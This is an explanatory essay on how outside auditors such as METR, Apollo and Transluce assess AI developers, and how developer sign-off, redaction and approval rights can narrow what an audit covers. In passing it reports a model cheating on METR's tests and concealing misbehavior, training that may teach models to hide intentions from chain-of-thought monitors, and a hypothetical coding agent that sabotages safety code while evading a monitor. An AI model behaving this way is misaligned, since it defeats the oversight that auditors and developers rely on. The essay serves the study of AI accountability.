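# Risks when an AI developer signs off on its auditor's description of its system

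## How outside audits of AI developers work

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable AI models and keep much of what they know about them private, including how they trained them, which versions they use internally and which safeguards they have switched on. They test their own systems for dangerous behavior and publish some of the results. Customers, governments and the public have reason not to rely on that testing alone, because a company that finds a serious danger in its product may have to delay the product's release. In an outside audit, people from another organization test the system, read the company's documents and report their conclusions.

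Outside auditors need the developer's help at almost every step. The developer tells them what the system consists of, supplies the version they test, and often reads their drafts before publication. Sign-off is any act by which the audited developer confirms, corrects or approves part of an auditor's work. It can make an audit more accurate, because the developer knows things that nobody else does, but it can also determine in advance what the audit will examine.

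### Evaluations, reviews and audits

People in the field use "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for stricter outside checks on AI companies, defines it more precisely. The paper's broadest term is assessment, which covers evaluation and verification. Evaluation means measuring or analyzing the properties of a model, a system or the organization that runs it. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. The paper defines an audit as a methodical, evidence-based examination, by someone qualified, of an organization's activities, records, technology and claims. Its purpose is to give assurance that the organization's statements are accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both.

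An evaluation, in the usual sense, is narrower than an audit. Testers give a model a set of tasks and score the results. A good score on a virology test is some evidence of what the model knows, but very little evidence of whether the company's safeguards work or whether the company followed its own safety policy before release.

In a review of a risk report, outsiders judge a developer's written argument that its model poses little danger. An early example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of AI systems, considered whether Anthropic had given enough information for each of its main claims, whether the reasoning held, and whether METR agreed. It agreed that the risk was low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), however,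 METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

Reviews also make sense where repeating the developer's experiments would cost too much. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such a case. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to see how far a malicious user could get. Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked outside groups to criticize its methods and results instead. It changed the training process in response and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected.

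Full audits are rarer. Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing as they define it did not yet exist in December 2025, although they also counted METR's 2025 review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. The distinction between a review and an audit is evidently not sharp. A review of one risk report mainly leaves out the company's other systems, its security, its decisions, and how all of these compare with a law, an industry standard or the company's own promises.

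Accountants distinguish attestation from direct examination. In attestation, as the term is commonly understood, the client writes an account of something and the auditor gives an opinion on it. In direct examination, the auditor measures the thing itself. American examination standards used to require the client's own statement first, according to CPA Academy, a course provider for accountants. In 2020 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants dropped that requirement for a new type of engagement, in which an accountant may measure the subject against set criteria and report the result even if the client has not measured anything (AICPA, 2020). American rules class both types as attestation and call the older one "assertion-based". Both require the accountant to be independent of the client, according to MNCPA, the Minnesota accountants' society, so they differ in who produces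 the first account.

METR's review of the sabotage report was close to attestation, because Anthropic wrote the argument and METR gave an opinion on it. When METR runs its own tasks on a model, it comes closer to direct examination. Neither label fits perfectly, because METR's review also drew on its earlier measurements of Claude models, and a tester who measures a model directly still usually takes the developer's word for which model it is. But a reviewer of someone else's account starts with the questions its author chose, and has to make a deliberate effort to ask others.

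### Who does the work, and what they receive

METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them. Apollo Research focuses on testing for deception. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Commercial firms include Irregular, which tests what models can do in cyberattacks, and Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which test how well safeguards hold up. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole specialized workforce is probably a few hundred full-time people. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and payment does not depend on the result.

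What these groups get from a developer falls under four heads: access to the model, documents, written answers and interviews.

Audits differ most in how much access testers have to the model. With black-box access, testers can send inputs and read outputs, much as a customer does. Gray-box access also shows them some of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. White-box access lets them examine the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Some testers also get a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse harmful requests, so that they can measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

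The documents an auditor reviews may include unredacted risk reports and the developer's internal criticism of them. The developer's written answers are often assurances, which are statements that a fact the auditor relies on is true. Interviews let the auditor compare those statements with what individual employees believe.

Most evaluators get far less access than this. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most had only black-box access, and testing periods seldom lasted more than a few weeks. The deepest arrangements they knew of, those with METR, Apollo and the two government institutes, consisted of testing through the developer's interface, some private documents, chain of thought, helpful-only versions, private assurances and a single staff interview. OpenAI reported that several organizations could read GPT-5's chain of thought directly, but Brundage and colleagues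 regarded that kind of access as rare and usually limited, sometimes to a fixed set of examples.

### What has to be settled before testing starts

Suppose a developer's engineers use a coding agent, a model that writes and changes software with little supervision, and the developer invites an auditor to find out whether the agent could sabotage the company's research. Somebody has to settle several things before testing starts.

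| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| System description | The account of what the auditor is examining: model versions, training, tools, safeguards, monitoring and uses | The spring version of the agent; it can edit research code but cannot reach the internet; a second model reads every session and flags suspicious changes |
| Test setup | The model version, prompts, tools, software, budget and scoring rules in an evaluation | The same version, in a copy of the codebase, with two hours per task; the agent succeeds if it plants a flaw and the monitor misses it |
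| Threat model | A stated account of who or what could cause which harm, and by what route | The agent, acting on its own, weakens the code that trains later models to be safe |
| Scope | The systems, periods, risks and questions that the audit covers | This agent, from March to June, sabotage only; theft of the model is out |

An audit's framing is the choice of system description, test setup and threat model, which largely determines what the audit covers.

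Suppose, in the same example, that a small research team uses a newer version of the agent and has turned the monitor off because it slowed the work down. If the system description omits that team, the auditor will test the older agent with the monitor running, and may correctly report that the monitor catches nearly everything. This can happen without anyone lying, since whoever wrote the description may not have known about the team, or may have thought of its agent as an experiment and not as part of the system.

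### One engagement from first draft to publication

The appendix to METR's 2025 review describes in unusual detail how an outside audit proceeds. Anthropic supplied or confirmed something at each step.

1. **The subject.** Anthropic wrote the risk report, defined "sabotage risk" and picked out nine routes by which a model's sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe. It left other dangers aside, such as help for novices who want biological weapons. A few METR employees had commented informally on early drafts.
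2. **The documents.** On August 20, 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft that included the redactions it proposed. It soon added a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, and allowed METR to talk to Apollo about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model.
3. **The assurances.** METR sent a checklist of ten assumptions that it wanted to make and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. Among them were that the model had no surprising abilities unknown to METR, and that Anthropic knew of nothing else essential to judging its dangerous capabilities. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.
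4. **The interviews.** METR asked to speak with employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic put out a call for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had managed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.
5. **The follow-up questions.** METR asked for more on five matters, including the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors and the growth in computing power between models. Anthropic supplied estimates of that growth, which METR could not directly verify. METR also considered testing the monitors with its own collection of model misbehavior, and dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the behaviors in the collection did not closely match those the monitors looked for.
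6. **The revisions.** Both sides rewrote. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published one lists 9 and 3. Anthropic had dealt with many of the first set, and some of the remaining issues were new.
7. **The publication review.** Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic read METR's text before release. METR understood informally that this was a check for confidential information and gave Anthropic no say over its conclusions. Anthropic made no changes, and the review is dated October 28.

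The sixth step makes a published review hard for outsiders to interpret, because a short list of complaints may mean that the report was good from the start or that the reviewer had already helped to fix it. In a later engagement, METR (2026) addressed this by writing two reviews of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the version it first received and one of the revision, with an appendix on the differences. METR told readers to prefer the first review.

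Confidentiality also restricts what the auditor's own staff can know. METR sorts information into six levels of sensitivity and, at the most restricted end, lets only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model (METR, 2026). This protects the developer's secrets but presumably leaves fewer colleagues to spot mistakes. In the 2025 engagement, METR later got permission to share the material with the rest of its core staff.

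The follow-up questions also turned up an error. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalized in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down while still having them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence in its own possession that the pressure may not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the risk report.

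### Why an auditor has to ask

An auditor can sometimes test a model without the developer's help. METR has evaluated several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, and lists those evaluations as having had no company involvement. This is a reasonable way to find out what a released model can do, but the auditor doesn't learn how the company trained the model, what systems it runs internally, or who monitors them.

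When a model stays on the developer's computers, outside testers have to partly trust the developer about which model they are testing. Brundage and colleagues report that when demand is high, providers sometimes substitute a weaker or compressed version without telling the testers, and that providers sometimes update a model halfway through an evaluation. Testers have limited ways to detect these changes. The version they test may also differ from the one customers or employees use.

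Negative facts are the hardest for an outside auditor to establish, such as that no stronger version exists, that no team has switched off a safeguard, or that nobody has seen the model underperform on purpose. Brundage and colleagues call part of this the completeness problem, the difficulty of confirming that the developer has disclosed every relevant system, training run and decision process. More access to one model does not solve this problem, because an auditor could read every weight in the example's coding agent and still not learn that a research team was using another one.

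Auditors may come to depend less on what developers tell them. Brundage and colleagues suggested using statistical "signatures" to check that the audited model matches the deployed one, random samples from the company's logs, and records of computing use that would reveal a large undisclosed training run. They did not think the most demanding forms of auditing were feasible yet. For now, an auditor has to ask the developer what the system is and then look for other evidence from inside the company to test the answer, as METR tried to do with its one interview.

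## What developers approve in current testing agreements

Anthropic read METR's 2025 review before publication, and METR understood informally that the company was checking only for secrets. That understanding did not settle what Anthropic could have done if it had disliked the review. Developers and evaluators have since published parts of their terms, so outsiders can see which powers the developer held in several later engagements.

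Sign-off covers four different acts. In a factual correction, the developer points out errors in a draft and the auditor decides what to change. In an assurance, the developer states that a fact the auditor relies on is true. In a confidentiality review, the developer checks a draft for secrets and may ask for redactions. An approval right gives the developer legal power to stop or change what the auditor examines or publishes. One set of comments on a draft can mix several of these acts, and some published terms give one act the effect of another.

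### Factual correction

In a pilot in early 2026, METR largely limited developers' review to factual correction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set themselves running without human knowledge or permission. One week before planned publication, METR sent the companies a draft and told them it was giving notice, not asking for their approval. In response to their comments, it made minor edits to improve accuracy or add information.

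OpenAI's usual terms have been stricter. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it reviews and approves outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under such terms, OpenAI can withhold approval if it disagrees with an assessor about a fact, so the assessor no longer makes the final decision about what counts as an error.

Corrections are harder to judge when a statement mixes fact and judgment. Suppose the auditor's draft says that the company runs the coding agent without monitoring, because a small research team had turned off the monitor on its copy. The developer calls this an error, since the team's copy is an experiment and every copy in the official system has a monitor. The developer should certainly be able to correct the auditor about whether the team turned the monitor off, which is a matter of record. But its objection depends on whether the audit should cover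 the team's copy, which is a choice about scope. If the auditor accepts the objection as an ordinary correction, the auditor will delete the most important finding in the draft.

### Assurance

A developer's assurances change the auditor's assumptions rather than its text. When METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked partly from OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire about key claims. In the pilot, METR concluded that companies could probably monitor their models by reading the models' written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence included statements by the companies that they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. METR also considered how well models performed on four benchmarks without reasoning, and experiments on how misleading their reasoning can be.

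The word "intentionally" matters in a statement like that because a company could truthfully deny intending an effect that its training produced by accident. Anthropic had to correct itself about such effects in 2025.

Readers may not get to see the exact wording of a developer's assurances. Lucas Sato, a member of METR's technical staff, wrote that METR's redactions from its 2025 report on GPT-5 included details of the "assurance checklist" and its specific language, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions. However, readers can't check whether OpenAI's assurances were as broad as METR took them to be.

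Under Apollo Research's 2026 agreement with OpenAI, Apollo's staff will talk to OpenAI employees, but they cannot publish information based on those discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms from Apollo's announcement. The rule has an obvious justification, since an engineer may be mistaken or out of date, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for what it says. But it also gives OpenAI's assurance some of the force of an approval right, because OpenAI can keep a true and important fact out of the report by declining to attest to it, if Apollo cannot establish it independently. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn what was left out.

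### Confidentiality review

A confidentiality review lets the developer remove information from a report without changing its conclusions. Few evaluators object to it in principle. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the usual reasons for secrecy: some safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. METR, an evaluator, called it "very reasonable" for developers to check outside reports for accidental disclosures. Developers would presumably share much less without that check.

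In most published cases, the redactions look tolerable. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report after reading a version with five passages that the public version omits. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to indicate where its conclusions draw on non-public evidence, so readers at least know which judgments they have to take on trust.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its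 findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Formally, this was still a confidentiality review. It left METR's conclusions intact, and Anthropic later said that it broadly agreed with them. But because of the redactions, readers could not examine METR's argument and had to accept or reject its conclusions as expert opinion. This matters more because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it, so another expert who saw the same material might reasonably have reached a different view.

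Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and trade, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to request the missing material. In a reply dated December 4, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide either the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

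Two months before this exchange, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity explained the harm in such a trade-off. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. An accountant's opinion on books that nobody else has seen is still useful, because accountants largely agree on how to measure profit. Evaluators of AI risk have no comparable agreement yet, so they need outside criticism of their reasoning more than accountants do, and heavy redaction prevents it.

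The November redactions do not look like an attempt to suppress bad news. On the same day, under the same redaction terms, METR published a companion piece that partly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the redacted evidence would make the situation look better or worse.

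Some agreements restrict a developer's reasons for requesting redactions. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This limit is useful but probably hard to enforce, because most embarrassing facts about a company's internal systems are also confidential, as the research team's switched-off monitor would be. The auditor's right to say that a redaction mattered likely protects readers more, because it doesn't depend on proving why the developer asked for the redaction.

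### Approval right

METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note on independence. METR had tested the model under a standard nondisclosure agreement and received sensitive information, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams "required review and approval" of the post. METR added in a footnote that it and OpenAI informally understood the review to be a check for confidential information and intellectual property, not an approval of conclusions about safety or risk. METR reported that it made no changes to its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, and no other changes it considered problematic.

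According to the footnote, METR could publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, or as accountability that the public could rely on METR to provide. It still considered the work an excellent step forward, and supported trying such evaluations without the added friction of a formal oversight relationship.

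In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The excerpts are illustrative, so they may not match what METR signed. One lets an assessor use its work for research and publication only if the use is non-commercial, discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information and has OpenAI's prior written approval. The same excerpt defines confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models and any work the assessor produced using them. Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential too.

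When definitions are this broad, a right to check for secrets is nearly the same as a right of approval. If an assessor discovers that an unreleased model lies to its users, that finding is itself OpenAI's confidential information. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years for anything that is not a trade secret, and exempts noncommercial research on versions that OpenAI has made generally available. But a finding about a dangerous model is most useful before release, when OpenAI has the most control over the finding.

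OpenAI does not seem to have used its power over the GPT-5.6 Sol post to protect its image, since the post it approved reported that the model cheated on METR's tests and had concealed misbehavior. This is decent evidence that the informal understanding held, but weaker evidence that the legal right had no effect. METR's statement covers only changes made in response to the review, and a writer who knows that a company's lawyers must approve a text can leave something out before they see it.

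### The pilot with four companies

METR negotiated different terms for its pilot, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report itself, and METR called this "a meaningful improvement" over earlier arrangements.

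The companies also had to approve any disclosure of non-public information about themselves, and until a company gave that approval, it could leave silently at any time and for any reason. A company could apparently have read METR's private report on it, disliked the findings and left without the public ever learning that it had taken part. All four named companies stayed. Readers can't know whether another company began and withdrew, and a report on only the companies that chose to remain may make the industry look somewhat safer than it is.

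Companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgment. Several supporting details were redacted without a note. The report's statement that nobody had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where noted, therefore depends on METR's judgment of what a reader would want to know.

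METR said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it asked for clearer future standards on what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

### Embedded assessors

In the autumn of 2026, developers began to let outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators, called embedded assessors, have access similar to an employee's, although it varies a good deal.

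Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give such access to a team like METR's. The team would verify that Anthropic kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how Anthropic trains them. Anthropic announced on October 15 that the work had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees had company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could require redactions of some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), on the French technology site Clubic, reported that Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face,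 a platform for sharing AI models.

A month later, on November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Each organization has its own task and, to some extent, its own terms.

- **METR** will look for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that the developer did not intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success. Within that run and the access the two sides have agreed on, METR sets its own priorities.
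- **Apollo Research** will send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the means of controlling them.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and to Mowshowitz this looked much like contract work.

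OpenAI and Apollo Research describe the same pilot differently in their announcements. OpenAI lists four claims for Apollo to assess, including that training did not incentivize subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the same four subjects as open questions. The evidence may turn out to be identical, but a team checking a company's claims has more reason to stop once it has found enough support for them than a team investigating an open question does.

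Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one assessor's terms. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member on the assessment and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

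The Transluce agreement goes further than redaction for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one of these models but cannot publish any results about them, however alarming. OpenAI's leadership could not keep such a finding to itself, because the full, unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. This lets someone outside management check the evidence, which is more than Anthropic offered the British parliament, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

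OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before the findings were published. Computer security researchers commonly give software makers such a period so that criminals cannot exploit a flaw before it is fixed. A delay is less suitable when an evaluation finds that a company's tests are poor, because criminals have nothing to exploit and the finding might not be published until after a model is released.

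Critics objected mainly to the amount of access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged employee-level access on September 12, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought the program fell far short of this. Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable to an employee's. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users. The public learned this less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the program. Apollo had insisted on what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, readers might have mistaken an inconclusive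 report for a reassuring one.

### The four arrangements compared

| | GPT-5.6 Sol test, June 2026 | METR's pilot, February to March 2026 | METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the scope** | METR chose its tests; OpenAI supplied the model versions and internal information | METR designed the process; the companies supplied models and information | Anthropic's pledge named the broad tasks; METR has employee-like access | OpenAI and each assessor agree on it; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more access |
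| **Who may redact** | OpenAI, through its approval of the post | Each company, for non-public information about itself | Anthropic, for certain sensitive information; for METR's November reports, any non-public information | OpenAI, for confidential information; Transluce also cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| **Who may delay** | OpenAI, by withholding approval | No company had a right of approval; each got a week's notice | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI may request a delay |
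| **Who may withdraw** | OpenAI could block conclusions based on non-public information, with much the same effect | Any company, silently, until it approved disclosures | The arrangement is voluntary for Anthropic | The pilots are voluntary for OpenAI; Transluce's lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months |
| **Disclosure of limits** | METR disclosed the approval requirement | METR noted redactions that it judged highly relevant | METR may say whether Anthropic redacted and whether its findings depended on that | Apollo may explain redactions and refused attestations; Transluce will publish its access requests and OpenAI's answers |

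Most of the entries in the last row give the evaluator a right but don't require it to use it. METR may tell readers that a redaction mattered, and it did so in November 2026. An evaluator more worried about losing its client could have the same right and never use it. Transluce has gone a little further by promising in advance to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It has also adopted a published standard, AEF-1, for documenting the conditions of its work, and readers can hold it to both commitments.

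### Influence outside the contract

A contract shows the most that a developer could have forced on its auditor. It also helps readers judge how much to infer when an auditor reports no problems. If METR has the right to disclose that a redaction affected its findings, its statement that none did is some evidence that this is true, but the same statement from an evaluator under a gag clause would be very weak evidence.

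An auditor may make concessions without being asked, and the contract won't show them. METR was unusually frank about this in its account of the pilot, writing that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected both the design of the process and smaller decisions along the way. The silent exit was one result. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. METR still stands by its conclusions.

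Some of these choices are ordinary good practice, since a careful author drops weak and irrelevant claims about anyone. Avoiding comparisons withholds more from the public, because customers and regulators would want to know whether one of the four companies monitors its agents much worse than the rest, and METR had seen evidence from all four.

The companies in the pilot had no right to approve the public report, but METR says it still softened the report slightly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had a full right of approval, and METR reports no change to its conclusions. Two cases are limited evidence, and both accounts come from METR, but they suggest that a developer's influence doesn't closely match its legal power. They also suggest that removing an approval clause from a contract will not remove influence that comes from the auditor's need for future access.

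Anthropic addresses part of this problem by saying in its criteria that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence, since it refuses even donations that frontier AI company employees make or direct. Operational independence is harder for any evaluator that needs the developer's models, computers and desks to do its work.

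Testing agreements do not cover personal ties between an auditor's staff and a developer's. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic is free to revoke any authority METR has over it.

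After Gyges wrote in September, METR published a partial disagreement with Anthropic in November. This counts somewhat against the bleakest reading, because friendship did not stop METR from publishing. The objection about revocable authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's promise not to veto reports protects only what METR writes from material it already has. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could publish its account of what had happened, but it would have no internal evidence for its next assessment.

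## Why an agreed description can narrow an audit

A developer can limit an audit without using any contractual power over it if the developer and auditor begin by agreeing on a system description that omits the most serious danger.

The argument that sign-off makes this more likely has five premises:

1. The auditor chooses tests on the basis of the system description.
2. The developer knows more about the system than the auditor does.
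3. Errors and omissions in the description therefore carry over into the tests.
4. Once both sides have agreed on a text, reopening it is costly.
5. Readers take the developer's agreement as confirmation that the auditor examined the right things.

If all five premises are true, sign-off narrows an audit while making it look more reliable. But each premise has exceptions, some of them large.

### How far the premises hold

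An auditor who reads that a coding agent cannot reach the internet has little reason to test whether it would send stolen files to an outside server. Time is short, so the auditor has to skip some tests, and the description affects which ones. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the scope of any assessment that uses non-public information. They want auditors to define their own measures and criteria, and not merely validate the approaches a company has already picked. An auditor with a standard set of tests will catch some things that the developer left out. But standard tests mostly measure what a model can do, and tests of that kind depend only loosely on the description. Tests of safeguards and internal use depend on it heavily, because an auditor has to know that a team exists before checking whether a safeguard works in that team's setup.

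A developer can find out more about its system than its auditor can, but it doesn't necessarily know more, because a large company can have evidence that it hasn't taken into account. In 2025, for example, Anthropic had to correct its own answer about training pressure on a model's chain of thought, using evidence it already had. The developer's greater ability to find out is enough for the argument. It is also more worrying in one respect than greater knowledge would be, because a developer that hasn't looked can sign a false description in good faith.

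*Aggressive Reporting and Probabilistic Auditing in a Principles-Based Environment* (Bijkerk, Karamychev and Swank, 2013), an economics paper, models a firm that knows its own value and an auditor who knows only that the value lies between 0 and 1. The firm reports a value and wants the public to overestimate it. The auditor wants the public to have an accurate figure and can learn the true value by investigating, but both sides bear part of the cost. In the outcomes the paper focuses on, the auditor investigates only some reports, and is generally more likely to investigate reports of higher values. Firms with high values also report them less precisely than firms with low values do. If the firm bears enough of the cost, the prospect of an investigation discourages exaggeration but does not end it.

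An AI auditor could likewise look hardest at the most favorable parts of a description, such as a statement that the monitor catches nearly everything. This is a sensible defense against exaggeration, but it does much less against omission. If the description leaves out a whole team, it contains no favorable claim about that team for the auditor to doubt. The model also assumes that an investigation always uncovers the truth, which no current test of an AI system can guarantee.

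An omission carries over into the tests only if the auditor fails to notice it, and there is some evidence that people are bad at noticing omissions. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied diagrams that sort a system's possible failures into categories. They found that people were "quite insensitive" to what a diagram left out, and judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches. If auditors react in the same way, a developer that lists one safeguard under four headings could draw undue attention to it. Auditors have more practice at looking for gaps and may do better. Other researchers have tested directly whether they do.

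Such gaps can lead to what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error", in which an auditor examines part of a system, or a simplified version of it, and draws a conclusion about the whole. In the coding agent example, an auditor would make this error by testing only the monitored version and declaring the company's research safe from sabotage.

Reviewers catch some omissions. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noticed that the core threat models in Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, did not include cyberattacks. Mowshowitz understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but still found the choice odd. Both gaps were in lists of dangers, which an informed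 reader can compare with their own list. Outsiders have no list of their own for a company's internal teams and model versions, so an auditor is much more likely to notice a missing danger than a missing fact about the system.

Reopening an agreed text is much harder in some audits than in others. METR's questions in 2025 led Anthropic to revise parts of its risk report, and in 2026 METR wrote a second version of a review to allow for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Neither side seems to have treated the text as settled. However, these were reviews of documents, where reopening a point mostly means more questions and some rewriting. An auditor who learns about the newer coding agent after spending four weeks of a six-week engagement testing the older one has to start again with two weeks left. The auditor would also be questioning something the developer's staff have already confirmed,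 which is awkward without a specific reason. An agreed text therefore seems hard to reopen over a late discovery or a vague suspicion, but not over a clear error that the auditor finds early.

An agreed text can also outlast the system it describes. Anthropic intended its 2025 assessment to apply to future models within a stated scope, as METR noted, so a mistake in it could have affected conclusions about those models too. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that a finding lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. This would force both sides to reopen the text when the system changes. It would help less with a description that was wrong from the start, because no later change would trigger a review.

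The premise about readers is the most speculative. Auditors can warn readers about the limits of their work, as METR did in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and careful readers will presumably listen. Readers are also partly right to find agreement reassuring. A developer's confirmation that its coding agent has a monitor is decent evidence that the monitor exists but very weak evidence that every copy of the agent has one, and a hurried reader may not notice the difference. But the argument holds without this premise, because an audit that misses a danger leaves the danger in place whatever readers believe. Readers who believe the audit may also rely on the system more than they otherwise would.

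### Honest error, convenient omission and deliberate shaping

A description can be wrong or incomplete for three reasons, and only one of them involves bad faith.

An honest error occurs when the person who wrote the description did not know the truth, perhaps because nobody had mentioned the research team's newer agent. Such errors can make the company look better or worse than it is, since the same person might just as easily forget to mention a safeguard.

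A convenient omission happens when someone who knows about the team, or could easily find out, leaves it out of the description for a plausible reason, such as that its agent is an experiment, and has no incentive to think harder about it. Nobody has to intend to mislead the auditor. The reason may be a good one, but people accept such reasons more readily when the result suits them.

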